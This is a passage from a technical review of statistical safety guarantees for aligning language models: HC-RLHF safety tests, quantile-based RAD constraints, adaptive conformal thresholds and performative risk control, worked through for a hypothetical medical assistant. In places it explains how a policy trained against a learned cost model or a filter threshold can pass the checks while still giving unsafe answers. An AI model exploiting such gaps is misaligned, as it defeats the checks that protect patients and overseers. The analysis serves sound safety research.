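The added term makes the constraint stricter than the test, so that the trained policy is likely to pass. K depends on the size of the training batches and of the test set. The trained policy then answers the test prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and the method returns the policy only if

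average cost + t × s/√m ≤ d

Here m is the number of test answers, s is the standard deviation of their losses, and t is a quantile of Student's t-distribution, about 1.28 for a 10% chance of error and a large test.

Suppose d is 0, the costs have a standard deviation of 5, and there are 1,000 test answers. The policy passes if its average cost on the test is about −0.2 or lower. With training batches of 64 and the settings that Chittepu and colleagues recommend, the training constraint requires an average of about −3.6. A policy that meets this constraint can have a much higher average cost on the test and still pass.

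The guarantee holds because the method can return a policy that breaks the limit only if the upper bound falls below the policy's true average cost, and the chance of this is at most δ. The upper bound assumes that the average of the test costs is normally distributed, which is reasonable for a large sample without extreme costs. The printed algorithm omits the step of subtracting d from the costs before comparing the upper bound with zero, so a developer who followed it literally with a limit of −4 could return a policy with an average cost of −1.

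The learned cost model, not a person, scores every answer in the safety test. The guarantee therefore covers the average learned cost for prompts like those in the test, and doesn't directly limit how many answers are unsafe. An unsafe answer that the cost model scores at −8 even helps the policy pass. Chittepu and colleagues also trained the cost model only on comparisons, so an average cost of 0 has no fixed meaning.

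The HC-RLHF experiments used three small open models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B. The cost model classified 97% to 99% of the responses as safe. When the responses from HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF both counted as safe, the reward model scored HC-RLHF's higher 70% of the time for LLaMA3.2-3B and 92% for Qwen2.5-3B. These results are weak evidence of real improvement because they come from the same models used to train the policies.

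GPT-4's comparisons are more independent, and they show smaller gains. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 rated the HC-RLHF version of LLaMA3.2-3B less harmful than the Safe RLHF version 46 times and more harmful 29 times. It rated the HC-RLHF version more helpful 55 times and less helpful 30 times. Some of the gain in harmlessness may come from the stricter limit in training, which a developer could also use with Safe RLHF.

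To check the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues repeated the procedure 30 times with Qwen2-1.5B, a limit of 0 and an allowed error of 10%. None of the 30 policies broke the limit on a large held-out set. Thirty independent trials with no failures would be just enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate was below 10%, but these trials resampled the same data. All 30 policies also passed the safety test, so the experiment shows that pessimistic training worked, but not that the test would catch a policy that breaks the limit.

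In another experiment, they trained LLaMA3.2-3B once for each of five limits, using 72,000 prompts for training and 4,000 for the test. HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF met the limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12. One run per limit gives little evidence of how often either method would fail.

The medical developer could keep the structure of HC-RLHF but replace the learned costs with physicians' verdicts, scored 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The guarantee would then cover the violation rate. The developer should also replace the t-test with the exact binomial bound, because the t-test gives an upper bound of zero when none of the 299 answers contains a violation.

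### Constraining more than the average

A later method from the same group addresses the weakness of averages, but during training rather than in a test. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the new policy's costs with the reference policy's at every quantile. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), requires

∫ w(q) × max(Q₀(q) − Q(q), 0) dq ≥ κ

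where Q₀(q) and Q(q) are the q-th quantiles of cost under π₀ and π, w(q) sets how much each quantile counts, and κ is the required improvement.

With equal weights, this constraint allows the worst answers to get worse. Suppose 90% of π₀'s answers have a cost of 0 and the other 10% have a cost of 5. If π lowers the first group's cost to −12 and raises the second's to 50, the improvement is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which satisfies the constraint at κ = 10, the value used in the experiments. The increase from 5 to 50 doesn't reduce this total, because the formula replaces negative improvements with zero. Chittepu and colleagues' theorem therefore guarantees the full improvement only if costs don't rise at any quantile. Putting all the weight on the worst tenth, as CVaR does, would rule out this example.

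The cost model classified 88% to 97% of responses as safe across seven versions of Qwen2.5-3B trained with different weights, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. Two of the seven scored below Safe RLHF. The CVaR version scored highest, at 97%. Its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's, but the cost of its worst tenth of responses was lower, as intended.

GPT-4o-mini compared the CVaR version's answers with Safe RLHF's on prompts from HarmBench, which the developers hadn't used in training. It judged the CVaR version's answers less harmful 29% of the time and more harmful 25% of the time. This 4-point difference is smaller than the variation among the three training runs. Two other versions that emphasized high costs had larger leads, of 8 and 10 percentage points. RAD has no held-out safety test, so a developer using it would still have to test the finished policy.

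### Updating the threshold after each verdict

So far the developer has tested a policy and then left it alone. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, instead adjust the system after every case. They developed the method for prediction intervals and use the update

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the long-run target, αₜ is the error level used to compute the interval for case t, errₜ is 1 if the interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. After a miss, the method lowers the error level, which makes the next interval wider.

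Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, analyse a version that moves the threshold directly. For a filter in which a lower τ is stricter, it becomes

τₜ₊₁ = τₜ + γ(α − eₜ)

where eₜ is 1 if response t was a violation and 0 if it wasn't. With α = 5% and γ = 0.1, each violation lowers τ by 0.095, and each other case raises it by 0.005. Nineteen cases without a violation cancel one violation, so τ stays level on average when exactly one case in 20 is a violation.

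Adding up the changes over T cases gives

number of violations = αT + (τ₁ − τ_T₊₁)/γ

where τ_T₊₁ is the threshold after the last case. Suppose no response can have a cost below −5. Once τ falls to −5, the filter rejects everything and there can't be another violation, so τ never falls below about −5.1. Starting from τ = 0.4, the number of violations is therefore at most 0.05T + 55.

This argument doesn't require exchangeability or any other assumption about where the responses come from, so the bound still holds even if the developer retrains π against the latest threshold every night. No method based on a fixed calibration set can guarantee this.

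However, the bound allows 55 extra violations, which can all come at the start. If π begins by giving unsafe answers with a cost of −5, the first 57 reviewed answers can all be violations before the filter closes. The bound permits a violation rate of 10.5% over the first 1,000 cases and 5.55% over the first 10,000. Gibbs and Candès make the same point about their own bound, which they consider nearly tight for the worst case just after the start.

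A long run of safe answers from π can also make the filter slow to react to later violations, because τ keeps rising while the answers are safe. From τ = 5, it would take 106 violations in a row to close the filter. The developer can prevent this by capping τ at its calibrated value of 0.4, which doesn't weaken the upper bound on violations.

A larger step reduces the number of extra violations but makes the filter erratic. With γ = 1, the number of violations can exceed the 5% target by at most six, but a single violation lowers τ by almost a full point. Gui and colleagues prove that some instability is unavoidable if the long-run error rate must stay very close to its target from both sides. Even a filter with exactly a 5% chance of a violation in each case would have about 500 violations in 10,000 cases, give or take 22. To stay much closer to 500 than that, a method has to keep correcting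 for chance, so its true error rate moves above and below 5% even when nothing else has changed. Their result for one-sided limits implies that a developer who only wants to prevent too many violations can avoid most of this instability.

Gibbs and Candès tested their adaptive method on daily stock volatility, with intervals meant to contain 90% of the true values. Over two-year windows, its coverage varied no more than chance would explain. A fixed error level failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Gibbs and Candès showed results for four of 12 stocks, chosen because the fixed method had clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method did well on all 12. A follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), adds bounds for shorter periods without requiring the user to know how large the shifts are.

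In finance, the true value arrives the next day at no cost, but the medical assistant would need a physician's verdict for every update. If physicians review one in 50 answers at random, the 57 violations at the start could mean that about 2,850 patients received unsafe answers. The developer could avoid this by running the assistant without sending its answers to patients until τ settles, but the problem could recur after any later change to π. Mootz and colleagues cite work in robotics that replaces the conformal bound for each new case with a bound on the long-run average.

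### When the threshold changes the cases

A threshold can change the cases it applies to even if nobody retrains the policy. When the assistant declines a patient's question, the patient may reword it until they get an answer, and a stricter filter will lead more patients to try this. The developer can't sample the reworded questions before deploying the filter, so even a perfect test at that stage would use the wrong population of questions.

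*Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for this situation. "Performative" is the usual term for predictions that affect the outcomes they predict. The method's main assumption is that a small change in the threshold causes only a small change in the losses. The distribution of losses at any given cut-off may move by at most γ times the change in the threshold, measured by the average distance the losses would have to shift. The user has to supply a number S that is at least γ.

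Written for a filter in which a lower τ is stricter, the procedure is:

1. Start with a threshold that rejects everything.
2. Collect n labelled cases while the current threshold is in use.
3. Find the highest new threshold that satisfies the inequality below, and deploy it if it is higher than the current one.
4. Repeat with fresh cases, and stop when the threshold rises by less than a set minimum.

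estimated risk at new τ + margin for sampling error + S × (new τ − current τ) ≤ α

The last term on the left allows for the population's reaction. Suppose the current threshold is −1, the target is 5% and S is 0.1. At τ = −0.8, the estimated risk is 1.5%, the sampling margin is 1.5 percentage points, and the allowance for the reaction is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. These add up to the 5% target, so the developer can raise the threshold to −0.8 but no further in this round.

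The minimum step limits the number of rounds, and the method divides the allowed error among them in advance. With probability 1 − δ, every threshold it deploys has a risk of at most α in the population that threshold creates. The final threshold isn't needlessly strict, because its risk is within a chosen distance of α. If there are too few labels to guarantee both, the method keeps the threshold that rejects everything.

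The experiments used a public dataset on credit applications. A classifier estimated each applicant's risk of falling seriously behind on payments, and the system automatically approved applicants whose estimated risk was below a threshold. Li and colleagues simulated applicants' reaction to the threshold by letting them lower their estimated risk by 0.3 whenever that would get them approved. With 2,000 fresh cases per round, the procedure kept the risk below its 30% target whenever S was large enough for the theorem to apply, and also for some smaller values.

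The 30% target was lax because half the applicants in the sample later fell behind, so the system could approve up to 60% of that half and still meet it. The researchers also chose a fixed rule for the reaction, which let them calculate that γ was at most 1.38. A real-world developer would have to guess this bound. Li and colleagues suggest using knowledge of the problem to set S, but setting it too low removes the guarantee, and setting it too high leads to many small steps, each of which needs its own labels.

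The same framework could describe a developer who retrains π after every change in τ, because the threshold then determines which responses the policy produces. But the assumption of gradual change is much harder to defend when the policy is retrained. Training can move most of a policy's answers to just below the threshold, and a slightly higher threshold may let through a kind of unsafe answer that training had not previously rewarded. If raising τ by 0.1 increased the violation rate from 1% to 10%, γ would be at least 0.9, and an allowance based on S = 0.1 would cover only one percentage point of the nine-point increase. Testing each retrained policy before patients see its answers doesn't require assuming gradual change, so it is the safer use of the physicians' time for changes caused by training.
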